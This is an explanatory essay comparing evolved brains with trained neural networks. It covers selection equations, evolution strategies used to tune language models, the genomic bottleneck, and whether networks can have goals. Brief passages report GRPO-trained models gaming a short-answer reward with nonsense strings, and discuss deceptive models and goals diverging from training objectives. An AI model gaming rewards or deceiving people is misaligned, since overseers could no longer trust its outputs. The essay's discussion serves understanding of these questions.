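# Evolved brains and trained neural networks compared as sources of ability and of goals

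## What does it mean to say that evolution trained the brain?

Natural selection produced animal brains by acting on lineages (lines of ancestors and descendants) over hundreds of millions of years. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's chatbots and image recognisers, get their abilities from weeks or months of training, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the network until its outputs improve. From a distance the two processes look alike, because both turn something that works badly into something that works well through a huge number of small changes. People in AI therefore often talk as if evolution had "trained" the brain. Training can also be described as a kind of evolution. In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calls the main stage of training a language model (a network that produces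 text) "crappy evolution".

How closely training resembles evolution matters when asking whether a trained network can have goals, as an animal does. One common answer is that it can't, because networks did not evolve. Knowing what evolution and training each change helps show what that answer assumes.

### Natural selection

Natural selection requires that the animals in a population differ from one another, that offspring on average resemble their parents in these differences, and that the differences affect how many descendants each animal leaves. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to these conditions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* illustrates the process with one of Darwin's examples. Wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey, starve less often and leave more cubs, and their cubs have long legs too. Over many generations,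 long legs spread through the population.

Selection made the gene variants behind long legs more common in the wolf population, without lengthening any individual wolf's legs. Brains evolved in the same way. Animals whose brains happened to work a little better left more descendants, so the gene variants that help to grow such brains spread. "Evolution trained the brain" is therefore shorthand for a change in a lineage, not in any individual animal's brain.

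Only some genes can take part in this. The genes in an animal's eggs or sperm can be passed on for any number of generations, but the genes in its body cells, including its brain cells, are copied only when those cells divide, and the copying ends when the animal dies.

Henry, Richard-Yris and colleagues (2009), in *Neonatal Handling Affects Durably Bonding and Social Development*, watched ten foals left undisturbed after birth. The foals first stood up 16 to 111 minutes after birth, about an hour on average, and first suckled roughly 45 minutes after that. An hour leaves very little time to learn to stand by trial and error. *Does Juvenile Play Programme the Equine Musculoskeletal System?* links the foal's early coordination to the horse's way of life, which involves covering long distances and outrunning predators. A foal that could soon keep up presumably had a better chance of growing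 up and breeding.

Selection may have brought this about through a fairly simple change. According to *Comparing Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Across Species*, large hoofed animals such as sheep and elk have longer pregnancies rather than brains that mature unusually fast, so they are born when the brain is ready for walking.

In the foal's case, selection changed which gene variants are common among horses. The feedback was the number of descendants that earlier horses left. A mare and a stallion pass on a genome, from which each foal has to grow its own brain. Erden (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, stresses that the genome encodes processes in cells rather than a blueprint of the finished animal, which takes shape as those processes run.

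### Learning within one life

Animals also change through lifetime learning, in which an animal's own experience changes its brain. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, gives the example of a bird that pecks at a red pellet while exploring. The pellet tastes good, and the bird learns to pick out red pellets and eat them. The feedback is the taste, which arrives within seconds and changes that same bird.

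An hour of experience just after birth seems to have affected how foals behaved a year later. Henry and colleagues also separated nine foals from their mothers at birth and handled them for about an hour. Six months later, only two of the nine joined in social play, compared with nine of the ten undisturbed foals. At one year, the handled foals spent about 39% of their time more than a metre from their peers, compared with 26% for the others. The study was small, with nineteen foals, and it can't separate the effect of handling from the effects of separation from the mother or late feeding. It also measured only the foals' behaviour, not their brains.

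Such changes do not enter a horse's genome. A mare's habits may affect how she treats her foal, but the foal still has to grow a brain from inherited genes and then learn for itself.

### How training changes a network

An artificial neural network is a long calculation. It takes in numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, multiplies and adds them in many layers, and outputs other numbers. The weights are the adjustable numbers in this calculation, and they determine which output follows from which input. They usually start out random, so the first outputs are useless.

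Butlin describes the training of AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. The training program feeds it an image, and the network assigns a probability to each category. The program then compares this output with the correct label and calculates the loss, a measure of error that is high if the network gave the right category a low probability. The program reduces the loss by gradient descent. For every weight, it works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. Then it changes all the weights a little, in the direction that most reduces the loss, and goes on to more images.

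Developers of a language model begin with pretraining, which applies gradient descent to a very large body of text. The model gets part of a passage and assigns probabilities to the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The token that actually comes next serves as the correct answer, so nobody has to write labels. According to Patel, Meta used 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.

Many developers then add reinforcement learning. The model produces an output and receives a numerical reward rather than the correct answer, and the training program changes the weights so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of its model GPT-3, this way, using people's judgements of how good the responses were. Reinforcement learning can also cover a series of actions, such as the moves in a video game. Butlin points out that an action may then earn no immediate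 reward but still be necessary for reaching a high score later. This doesn't happen in pretraining, because the model's guess about one word doesn't affect the text it gets next.

Training changes a language model's own weights, whereas selection changed the mix of genes among the foal's ancestors. The feedback in training is the model's error on each piece of text, followed by rewards, and none of it depends on whether the model leaves descendants. The developer can pass on the full set of weights, so every copy of the model starts with everything that training put there, as if a foal were born with its mother's brain, including her memories.

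Evolution and gradient descent also differ in how they use failures. In *The Resource Frame*, an essay on the site AI Prospects, the engineer Eric Drexler notes that an organism that fails to reproduce affects later generations only through the absence of its genes. In gradient descent, even a poor intermediate version of the network is useful, because its errors determine the direction of the next adjustment to its weights.

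Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model. The model can still adapt to the text it is given, for example by learning a made-up word that a user has just explained. This is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change the weights.

### Goals, functions and objectives

As a working definition, a goal is an outcome toward which a system steers its behaviour, adjusting when circumstances change. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes how psychologists test for this. Experimenters let a rat learn where to find water in a maze, then move the water. If the rat needs little further training to stop running to the old place, they take that as evidence of a goal, whereas if it keeps going there, they take that as evidence of a habit.

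It is hard to tell whether a newborn foal is steering toward milk or following a built-in routine. While handlers in a study by Henry and colleagues kept foals from their mothers, some of the foals searched for a teat in the air or on the handler. That looks more like a built-in routine, though a lost animal steering toward milk might also search in the wrong place. An older foal that follows its mother around a paddock, changing course when she does, is a better candidate for steering toward a goal.

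Something can have a function without having a goal. A heart has the function of pumping blood, roughly because evolution preserved hearts for pumping, and it can do this well or badly. But as Butlin says, the heart is not an agent, and it would be odd to say that it pursues anything. The working definition doesn't separate functions from goals very sharply, since a heart beats faster when the animal runs and a thermostat responds to the weather. Abel and Ho's account is more demanding because it requires a goal to combine with new knowledge. For example, a runner who wants to avoid injury will start to stretch after learning that stretching helps.

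A goal is also different from the objective of the process that made the system. Training has a fairly literal objective, since developers choose a loss and the program reduces it. Natural selection has no such target, although biologists can measure fitness, the expected contribution of a variant or its bearer to later generations. The foal's ancestors left many descendants, but the foal is looking for milk, not trying to leave descendants. Similarly, we can't conclude that a model steers toward a low loss, or toward anything, just because training reduced its loss.

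### The argument from evolution

The argument that networks cannot have goals goes like this:

1. Natural selection, acting on lineages, shaped brains.
2. No such process shaped artificial neural networks.
3. Therefore artificial neural networks cannot have goals.

The premise about networks needs a small qualification, because companies compare versions of a model on their users and keep the ones people like. Karpathy calls this "commercial evolution" in *The space of minds*. But nobody disputes that networks have no ancestry like the foal's.

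Even so, the conclusion doesn't follow. The premises establish only that brains and networks have different origins, and things with different origins can share a property. Birds and aircraft both fly, though only birds evolved. The argument needs a further premise that ties goals to an evolutionary origin, and people who find the argument convincing may differ on what that premise is.

They may think that evolution gave brains an ability that training cannot supply, and that having goals depends on this ability. Karpathy's remarks to Patel could suggest this. He gives the example of a zebra that runs after its mother minutes after birth, calls the skill "baked in", and says that engineers are not running the process that put it there. But he does not conclude that networks can't have goals, and he expects developers could make them somewhat more animal-like over time. This premise is about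 what training can produce, so experiments with trained networks are directly relevant to it.

Or they may think that a goal requires a history of selection, whatever the system can do now. On this view, a goal sets a standard by which behaviour succeeds or fails, and that standard must come from the system's history. Butlin defends a similar view, but he counts some kinds of learning as well as selection. He concludes that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and that purely pretrained language models are not. To rule out goals in all networks, one would have to say that only natural selection counts.

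Another possibility is that goals require a life to preserve. An animal that fails to find food dies, while nothing comparable happens to a model that gives a bad answer. The philosopher Maarten Boudry comes close to this view in *What Does AI Want?* He thinks the word "goal" covers two concepts: the drives of evolved creatures, which are tied to a sense of self and an urge to survive, and the narrow targets of digital systems, which involve neither. He argues that a deceptive model has nothing at stake once people are using it, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether the deception works.

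Boudry, however, is writing about existing systems, and he allows that selection "in the wild" could eventually produce AI with drives of its own. Other writers also make weaker claims than the argument's. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019) that AI systems never needed to evolve a survival instinct, and so could serve whatever goals people set for them. Drexler says that AI systems can and do show goal-directed behaviour, but he denies that current methods produce a basic drive to survive by default.

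These last claims concern a separate question, which is what goals training would produce if it produced any. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich summarise the optimists' argument that without natural selection there is no reason to expect drives for dominance or selfishness. They add that others call this false reassurance. Karpathy contrasts the pressures on animals, which had to survive, compete for status and reproduce, with those on language models, which had to imitate human text, collect task rewards and please users.

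People also use human evolution to argue that a system's goals may differ from what the process that shaped it selected for. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, points out that evolution could have given humans a single overriding desire for descendants, so that they sought hot meals only as a means to that end. Instead, humans want hot meals for their own sake. Whether trained networks would end up with a similar mismatch is a separate question from whether they can have goals at all. Someone could hold that networks have goals but that survival isn't one of them.

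## Do natural selection and gradient descent work in the same way?

Natural selection and gradient descent are surprisingly similar mathematically. Both make small changes that improve on the current state. They differ in where the information about good changes comes from and in what counts as an improvement. If only natural selection can produce goals, it must do something that gradient descent does not.

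### Two equations for moving uphill

The rule for gradient descent fits on one line:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss

In symbols, the update is θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ). Here θ is the list of all the weights, θ′ is the list after the update, and L(θ) is the loss of a network with the weights θ. The gradient ∇L(θ) lists the slope of the loss for each weight, and the step size α is a small number that the developers choose. If a weight is 0.50, its slope is 2 and the step size is 0.01, the weight becomes 0.48. Subtracting the slope times the step size lowers the loss, which is the same as moving uphill in performance.

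In 1979 the biologist Russell Lande published an equation of much the same form for populations, and applied it to the evolution of brain and body size. The review *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* describes it as the key tool for studying how traits evolve:

change in mean traits = genetic covariance matrix × gradient of log mean fitness

In symbols, Δz̄ = G∇ln W̄. Here z̄ is the list of a population's average traits, such as mean leg length and mean skull length in wolves, and Δz̄ is how much they change in one generation. W̄ is mean fitness, roughly the average number of offspring. The gradient of its logarithm again has one slope per trait. Each slope is the proportion by which mean fitness would rise if that trait's average went up by one unit.

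G is a table of the heritable variation in the population. Each diagonal entry is a trait's genetic variance, which measures how much the wolves differ in that trait for reasons their cubs reliably inherit. The other entries are covariances, which measure how much genes that raise one trait also tend to raise another.

Suppose that an extra centimetre of leg raises a wolf's fitness by 10% and that skull length has no effect on fitness. Suppose also that the genetic variance of leg length is 2 and its covariance with skull length is 1. In one generation, legs then lengthen by 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 cm, and skulls lengthen by 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 cm because of the covariance. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection*, a study of the plant *Brassica rapa*, calls the first kind of change a direct response to selection and the second an indirect response. If the wolves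 had no genetic differences in leg length, the variance and covariance would both be zero, and legs would not change even if many slow wolves starved.

Covariances can even move a trait in the direction that lowers fitness. Suppose the covariance between leg length and skull length is −1, skull length has a variance of 1, and an extra centimetre of skull raises fitness by 4%. Skull length then changes by −1 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.04 = −0.06 cm, so skulls shrink even though longer skulls would help. Mean fitness still rises by about 1.4%, because the gain from longer legs outweighs the loss from shorter skulls. In general, multiplying a fitness gradient by a table of variances and covariances never gives a step that lowers mean fitness, to a first approximation.

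So both equations describe local climbing, and neither process can go downhill to reach a higher hill beyond. They differ in what multiplies the gradient. In the simplest gradient descent, it is the same number for every weight, so the weights can move in any direction. In selection, it is the population's existing variation, which shrinks as selection uses it up and grows as mutation adds more.

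Selection follows a gradient, even though nothing in nature calculates one, because wolves with more cubs contribute more to the next generation. As *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* sets out, the mean trait after selection is an average in which each animal is weighted by its relative fitness. If the trait follows a bell curve with variance V, this weighted average differs from the old mean by V times the slope of log mean fitness. The cubs inherit only the genetic part of that difference, so the genetic variance replaces V, which gives Lande's equation for one trait.

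The derivation depends on the bell curve. Houchmandzadeh (2013), in *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations*, points out that the closely related equation used by breeders relies on a bell-shaped distribution of the parents' genotypes, which nobody can observe directly. The derivation also assumes that a wolf's fitness depends on its own traits and not on how common those traits are. In a small population, chance differences in survival add random changes that the equation leaves out.

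### When mutation becomes gradient descent

Lande's equation describes a population's averages. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved a more direct link for neural networks. Their procedure mutates a single network over and over:

1. Calculate the loss.
2. Add a small random number to every weight, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ.
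3. Calculate the loss again. If it has not risen, keep the mutation. If it has risen by ΔL, keep the mutation with probability e^(−kΔL), where k sets how strict the test is. Otherwise, go back to the old weights.
4. Repeat.

For a tiny mutation, the change in the loss depends only on the slopes. Every mutation that goes downhill has an equally likely mirror image that goes uphill, so if the program kept them all, they would cancel out on average. But it rejects some of the uphill ones, and more of them where the slope is steep. The network therefore drifts down the gradient on average, matching gradient descent with step size kσ²/2, plus random noise. If the program never accepts a worse network, the drift still points down the gradient, but its speed no longer depends on the steepness.

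Whitelam and colleagues checked this on networks learning to reproduce a sine wave. In a network with 90 weights, single evolutionary runs fluctuated around the path of gradient descent, and the average of 1,000 runs followed it closely. In a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 weights, the average of 100 runs gave nearly the same value for each weight as gradient descent did.

The match holds only if the mutations are small enough for the slopes to predict their effects. With larger mutations, the networks still learned but took a different path, and with very large ones they would not learn in any reasonable time. The noise averages out only over many runs from the same starting point, and life on Earth has had one run. The proof also covers only the simplest kind of evolution. Whitelam and colleagues say it does not extend to populations whose networks exchange information, or to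 mutations that change a network's architecture, and real lineages do something like both.

Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that mutation and selection have a creative power that gradient descent lacks just because one uses trial and error and the other uses calculus. When mutations are small, trial and error approximately follows the gradient, with some noise. Someone who thinks that goals require natural selection needs a different argument, such as one based on what selection rewards or on the fact that a lineage has a history.

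### The price of not knowing the gradient

Noisy gradient descent can be very slow. Suppose we make 1,000 mutants of a network with a million weights, each by moving the weights the same small distance in a random direction, and keep the best one. How much does it improve on the original network, compared with a gradient step of the same length?

To a first approximation, a step gains as much as an equally long step in the direction of steepest improvement, multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them. With a million dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to the best one. The cosines have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√1,000,000, or 1/1,000, so about half the mutants are slightly worse than the original. The best of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best mutant gains about 3.24/1,000,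 or 0.3%, of what the gradient step gains.

Assuming that all mutants move the same distance is only a small simplification, because random mutations drawn from a bell curve in many dimensions nearly all have about the same length, as Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) note in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*.

Making more mutants hardly helps. The best one would gain half as much as the gradient step only if the number of mutants had more than 60,000 digits. Calculating the exact gradient takes roughly as much computation as two extra passes through the network, whereas testing 1,000 mutants takes 1,000 passes.

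Keeping only the winner wastes the information from the other 999 tests. If the program instead averages all the mutations, weighting each by how much it helped and giving harmful ones negative weights, the resulting direction has a cosine of about √(1,000/1,000,000), or 3.2%. That is ten times that of the best single mutant, using the same tests.

This averaging is the basis of the modern form of evolution strategies, which date from the 1960s. Sarkar and colleagues worked out when these methods recover the true gradient. If a network has d weights and each mutation changes every weight by about σ, the mutation has a total length of about σ√d. As networks grow, σ must shrink faster than 1/√d for the average update to approach the gradient. If σ shrinks exactly at that rate, the update keeps extra terms that reflect how the slopes change. If it shrinks more slowly, the update can grow without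 limit.

### Giving credit to the right part

The mutated networks do badly because a test of the whole network doesn't show which of the million changes helped. AI researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

Backpropagation is the standard way to calculate the gradient. The program starts from the error at the output and works backwards through the layers. At each layer, it uses the chain rule of calculus to find how much the loss would change if each intermediate number were slightly higher. The slope for a weight is the signal that entered through that weight, multiplied by how strongly the resulting sum affects the loss. A single backward pass gives every weight its own correction.

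Natural selection doesn't give such detailed feedback. A wolf with excellent legs and poor eyesight leaves some number of cubs, but that number doesn't show that the legs helped and the eyes hurt. Having only one result for the whole organism also limits how much a genome can gain per generation.

A population can recover some of the missing detail statistically. In sexual reproduction, recombination shuffles the parents' genes, so a gene variant for longer legs ends up in wolves with good eyesight and wolves with bad eyesight. Over many wolves these differences tend to cancel out, and the variant spreads or declines according to its average effect. Without recombination, a helpful variant spreads or disappears with the genome it first appeared in, and two helpful variants that arise in different lineages can't end up in the same animal. Recombination separates genes imperfectly, because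 those close together on a chromosome are usually inherited together, so a mildly harmful variant can spread alongside a helpful one nearby.

An evolution strategy works out each weight's effect in a similar way. It raises each weight in some mutants and lowers it in others, and averaging over the mutants shows whether raising it tended to help. But the signal is weak when there are far more weights than mutants, as the 3.2% above shows.

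The example also understates what random mutation can achieve, because it treats all million weights as changing independently. Genetic mutations act through development, which can turn a small change into a large, coordinated one. Erden cites an experiment in which altering the pathways that regulate eye development made fruit flies grow fairly complete eye-like structures on their wings, without those structures having to evolve again piece by piece. A random change to a genome can therefore be much more useful than a random change to a million separate numbers, although most such changes, including eyes on wings, don't help the animal.

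### What each process can learn

How fast a process finds solutions is a separate question from which solutions it can find at all. If natural selection could find solutions that gradient descent could not, however long it ran, this would support the view that evolution gave brains abilities that training can't supply. Computer scientists have proved several results on this question, all in simplified models.

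Leslie Valiant proposed a well-known model of evolution in *Evolvability*, presented in 2007 and published in full in 2009. In his model, an organism is a rule that responds yes or no to each situation. A situation is a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether it is dark and whether a predator is near. Every situation has a best response. A rule scores +1 when it gives that response and −1 when it doesn't, and its performance is its average score.

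In each generation, the current rule produces a limited number of mutants, and a limited number of experiences give a rough estimate of how well each performs. A clearly better mutant replaces the current rule. If there isn't one, a mutant that does about as well replaces it. Valiant calls a family of rules evolvable if this process reliably gets close to perfect performance while the numbers of generations, mutants and experiences grow no faster than a polynomial in the number of facts, such as its square or cube.

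Valiant proved that rules of the form "yes if this, this and this are all true" are evolvable when all situations are equally likely. But parity rules, which answer yes if an odd number of certain facts are true, are not evolvable. If the right rule depends on ten facts and a mutant uses nine of them, the mutant agrees with the right rule in exactly half of all situations, no better than a coin toss. Being nearly right brings no advantage, so selection cannot reach the right rule through gradual improvement.

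Vitaly Feldman's *Evolvability from Learning Algorithms* (2008) proved that a family of rules is evolvable under Valiant's process if and only if a learner that never sees individual examples can learn it efficiently. This learner can only propose a rule and find out approximately how well the rule's answers correlate with the correct ones, which is called making a correlational statistical query.

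This equivalence depends on Valiant's assumption that any efficient procedure can generate the mutants. Feldman's proof uses this freedom to build a mutation scheme that carries out the learner's strategy, but nobody has shown that real genomes mutate this way. The model also assumes that every situation has a fixed best response, and it leaves out recombination and learning during an animal's lifetime. An animal that evolved the ability to learn might pick up rules that selection could not have built in directly.

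Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon reached a very different result for gradient descent in *On the Universality of Deep Learning* (2020). They proved that networks trained on one example at a time can learn any family of rules that any efficient algorithm can learn, including parity rules. To prove this, they designed a special network and chose its starting weights so that training in effect carries out the other algorithm. Ordinary networks are not designed this way, and their starting weights are random.

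Abbe and Sandon also found that the program loses this power, and can no longer learn parity rules, if it averages the gradient over many examples and the gradient contains a little noise. So the difference between the two sides in these proofs comes more from access to individual examples than from using calculus instead of mutation. Developers usually average over large batches, so everyday training is closer to Valiant's model of evolution than the main result suggests.

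These theorems don't support the idea that selection can reach rules that gradient descent can't. They also don't show that training a realistic network will produce everything a brain can do, because they concern what is possible for rules that answer yes or no, under conditions a mathematician chose.

### Language models tuned by mutation

Engineers have recently tried evolution strategies on language models. Earlier researchers had used populations of 10,000 or more for networks with at most a few million weights, so the method seemed hopeless for models with billions. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used a population of only 30 for models of that size.

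The experiment started with models already pretrained by gradient descent. In each round, the program made 30 copies of the model, added random noise to all the weights of each copy, and scored the copies on a task. It then moved the original weights by the average of the 30 noise patterns, each multiplied by how far its copy scored above or below the mean. The task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must reach a target number by doing arithmetic on a given set of numbers. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

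A Qwen model with 3 billion weights solved 10.0% of the puzzles before training and 60.5% after training with the evolution strategy. With GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method that follows gradients, it reached 32.5%. The evolution strategy did better on all seven models that Qiu and colleagues tested. In another test they rewarded short answers, and some models trained with GRPO learned to produce brief strings of nonsense symbols. The evolution strategy didn't lead to this, though the test covered only one model.

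Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the comparison on two smaller models and got a different picture. GRPO did better in seven of eight tests. They describe the gap as 3 to 4 percentage points, but on Countdown it was 22 points for one of the models. The two teams both tested these models on Countdown, with the following accuracies:

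| Model | Team | Evolution strategy | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

The GRPO scores differ far more between the teams than the evolution scores do, so the advantage that Qiu and colleagues found may come in large part from a weak GRPO set-up. Abdi and colleagues suggest that the scores may differ because of implementation, settings or evaluation. Their main finding was that evolution caused forgetting. As the Qwen model trained on Countdown with evolution, its score on an older test of everyday reasoning fell by about 10%, while the score of the model trained with GRPO held steady.

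In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) convincingly explain how 30 mutants can work at all, despite the arithmetic for a million weights. They trained a model with 4 billion weights on four tasks. After 300 rounds, the evolution strategy beat GRPO on all four. On Countdown, for instance, it scored 78.6% to GRPO's 74.5%. But in runs of 100 rounds per task, its total change to the weights was 87 to 107 times larger than GRPO's.

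Nearly all of that movement was a random walk in directions that barely affect the task. Hoy and colleagues derived a formula for how far such a walk ends up from its starting point, √(α²dT/N), where α is the step size, d the number of weights, T the number of rounds and N the population. With α = 0.00075, d ≈ 4 billion, T = 100 and N = 30, the formula gives about 87, and the distance they measured after the first task was 87.28. The model moved almost exactly as far as it would have if the scores had played no part. It still learned the task because the tiny useful part of each step added up, while the random part did little harm.

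After training on all four tasks in turn with the evolution strategy, the model's score on a general knowledge test had dropped from 77.5% to 73.8%, whereas with GRPO it rose to 78.3%. On a test of following instructions, however, the score rose by 2.2 points with the evolution strategy and fell by 1.3 with GRPO.

All these experiments began with a model trained by gradient descent, but Sarkar and colleagues also trained a small language model from scratch without gradients. Their method, EGGROLL, generates each mutation from two thin matrices instead of a full-sized one, which made training billion-weight models about a hundred times faster and allowed populations of up to 1,048,576. They found that pretraining, unlike fine-tuning, needs large populations. Their model predicted text slightly better than one trained by gradient descent (3.40 bits of error per byte against 3.58), but the two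 had different architectures, so this doesn't show that evolution is the better method.

*EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026), which tests models with up to 14 billion weights, finds that the thin matrices add little noise. For a 1,000-by-1,000 weight matrix, its formula gives a noise factor of about a million for ordinary random mutations, and the thinnest matrices add only about 4,000. Most of the noise comes from testing so many weights at once, as in the example with 1,000 mutants.

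Mutation and selection can therefore tune a large model about as well as gradients can, at least on narrow tasks. Anyone who claims that a network can't have goals because it was trained with gradient descent would have to explain why the same model, tuned to the same accuracy by mutation, would be any different. Defenders of the argument from evolution could reply that an evolution strategy is not natural selection either, since an engineer defines the score and nothing reproduces.

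### A moving target and a varied population

That reply points to differences that the equations don't remove. One is that the loss function usually doesn't change. During pretraining, the text and the measure of error stay the same, so weights that gave a low loss on Monday still give a low loss on Friday.

Fitness depends on an organism's surroundings, which keep changing and include other evolving organisms. When wolves get faster, slow deer die young, the deer become faster, and the wolves' extra speed no longer gets them as many meals. Lande's equation still applies in each generation, but with a new gradient each time. A lineage can therefore follow the gradient in every generation and be no fitter after a thousand, because its surroundings have changed.

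The contrast is weaker for reinforcement learning, where a model's actions affect which situations it faces. If developers train a game-playing program against copies of itself, its opponents improve as it does. Changing targets therefore don't occur only in nature, since developers can build them into training.

The other difference is that selection works on a population, whereas gradient descent usually works on one network. Erden suggests that training can be seen as selection, in which the random starting weights supply the variety and gradient descent strengthens the useful patterns. But this happens only once, because training has no way of adding fresh variety without disturbing what the network has learned. When a network moves on to a new task, nothing in the new loss protects its old skills.

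A population can keep alternatives in reserve. If deer disappear and wolves have to live on smaller prey in thick forest, gene variants for short legs may still exist in a few animals and can spread. Although the evolution strategies used on language models also use populations, they lack this reserve because the program merges all the mutants into one set of weights at the end of every round. This may partly explain why they did not prevent forgetting.

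## How much did evolution put into the brain?

Gradient descent may be able to find what natural selection found, but selection has had far more time. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec's claim that the sensory and motor parts of the human brain contain "a billion years of experience about the nature of the world". If that is right, a few months of training might not be enough to supply what a foal has at birth.

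A billion years is a high estimate for how long brains have been evolving. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) puts the start of brain evolution more than 500 million years ago, because trilobites had complex eyes 540 million years ago and such eyes would have been useless without a brain to process their signals. Life is at least 3.5 billion years old, so selection for better brains covers only about a seventh of its history. Brains also benefited from the earlier billions of years, since neurons depend on cellular machinery that single-celled ancestors evolved. The neocortex, the outer layer of a mammal's brain, had its basic plan by about 100 million years ago, and our species is only a few hundred thousand years old.

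We also can't infer how much information selection stored from how long it took. Almost everything a foal inherits from earlier horses comes as DNA, and we can calculate how much information DNA can hold.

### What fits in a genome

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, the rungs of the DNA ladder. Each pair can be one of four kinds, so it stores at most 2 bits. The whole genome therefore stores at most about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes.

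Zador compares this capacity with the brain's wiring. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons with at least 1,000 synapses (connections to other neurons) each, which makes 100 trillion synapses. Recording which of the 100 billion neurons a synapse leads to takes about 37 bits. A full list would need 3.7 × 10^15 bits, or roughly 460 terabytes. That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even without recording the strength of each connection.

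The wiring of a very small brain can fit in the genome. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table of which neuron connects to which needs 302 × 302, or about 91,000, bits. The worm's genome can hold about 200 million bits (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*). Worms of the same inbred strain do have largely the same wiring.

The human genome holds much less data than even a language model that is modest by today's standards. A model with 4 billion weights takes up 8 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight, which is about ten times the size of the genome.

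For a large brain, then, the genome can only contain rules for growing the wiring. A short rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" could wire a grid of any size. Zador calls this limit on what one generation's brains can pass to the next the genomic bottleneck. He suspects it helps animals, because a genome too small to store detailed solutions has to keep the patterns that work in many situations. He adds that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times larger than ours, so a small genome was not the only option. This point is fairly weak, since a longer genome need not contain more useful information. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, note that even in humans, much of the sequence is to some degree random.

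### Abilities without practice

Despite this limit, many animals can do complicated things with almost no experience. A foal, for example, stands within about an hour of birth. Spiders are ready to hunt when they hatch, and Zador says that most of what insects do is inborn. Mice react defensively to a dark shape that grows quickly overhead, as if a hawk were diving at them. Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023), in *Complex computation from developmental priors*, cite newly hatched turtles, which head for the sea.

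An experiment on deer mice separates inheritance from upbringing. Closely related species dig burrows with tunnels of different length and complexity. When foster mothers of one species raised pups of another, the pups grew up to dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

Inborn knowledge can also be crude. In *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns* (2005), Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato hatched chicks in darkness and showed them patterns of moving dots. The chicks preferred to approach dots that moved like the joints of a walking hen, but they were just as willing to approach dots that moved like a cat, a potential predator. It seems that chicks inherit something like a tendency to approach things that move like animals, and have to learn what their mother looks like.

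Natural selection should favour such head starts. Zador imagines two species that perform equally well as adults. One performs at 98% of its adult level at birth, while the other starts at 50% and needs a month to learn the rest. More of the first species survive that month, and they can breed sooner, so the first species outcompetes the second. Learning is useful when surroundings change faster than genes can. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit trees are.

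These examples show that evolution put real abilities into brains, but not that training couldn't do the same. An ability is "inborn" if the animal has it before any relevant experience of its own. Similarly, a fresh copy of a trained model can answer questions the first time anyone runs it. One could argue that evolution supplied something special because it fit so much ability into so small a genome. Shuvaev and colleagues tried to reproduce this.

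### Squeezing a network through a small genome

One network, the p-network (for "phenotype"), does the task, such as recognising handwritten digits. A smaller one, the g-network (for "genome"), generates the p-network's weights. Every neuron in the p-network has a label made of 0s and 1s, a little like the chemical tags that guide connections between real neurons. The g-network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the weight of the connection between them. Running it once for every pair builds the whole p-network.

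The digit recogniser had 636,010 adjustable numbers and the g-networks that built it had 1,973 in total, so the compression was 322-fold. Training went as follows:

1. Start with a p-network with random weights and train it briefly on the digits.
2. Train the g-network to predict the resulting weights from the neurons' labels.
3. Throw away the p-network and use the g-network to build a new one.
4. Repeat, 500 times in the case of the digits.

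Shuvaev and colleagues then tested p-networks that the g-network had just produced, without training them on any images first. Guessing among the ten categories would be right 10% of the time.

| Task | Compression | Accuracy when newly built | Accuracy of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

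Shuffling the generated weights reduced accuracy on the digits to the level of guessing, so the g-network had encoded which weight each connection should have, not just the right mix of large and small weights. In the video game BeamRider, a network newly built from weights compressed about 3,500-fold played nearly as well as a trained one.

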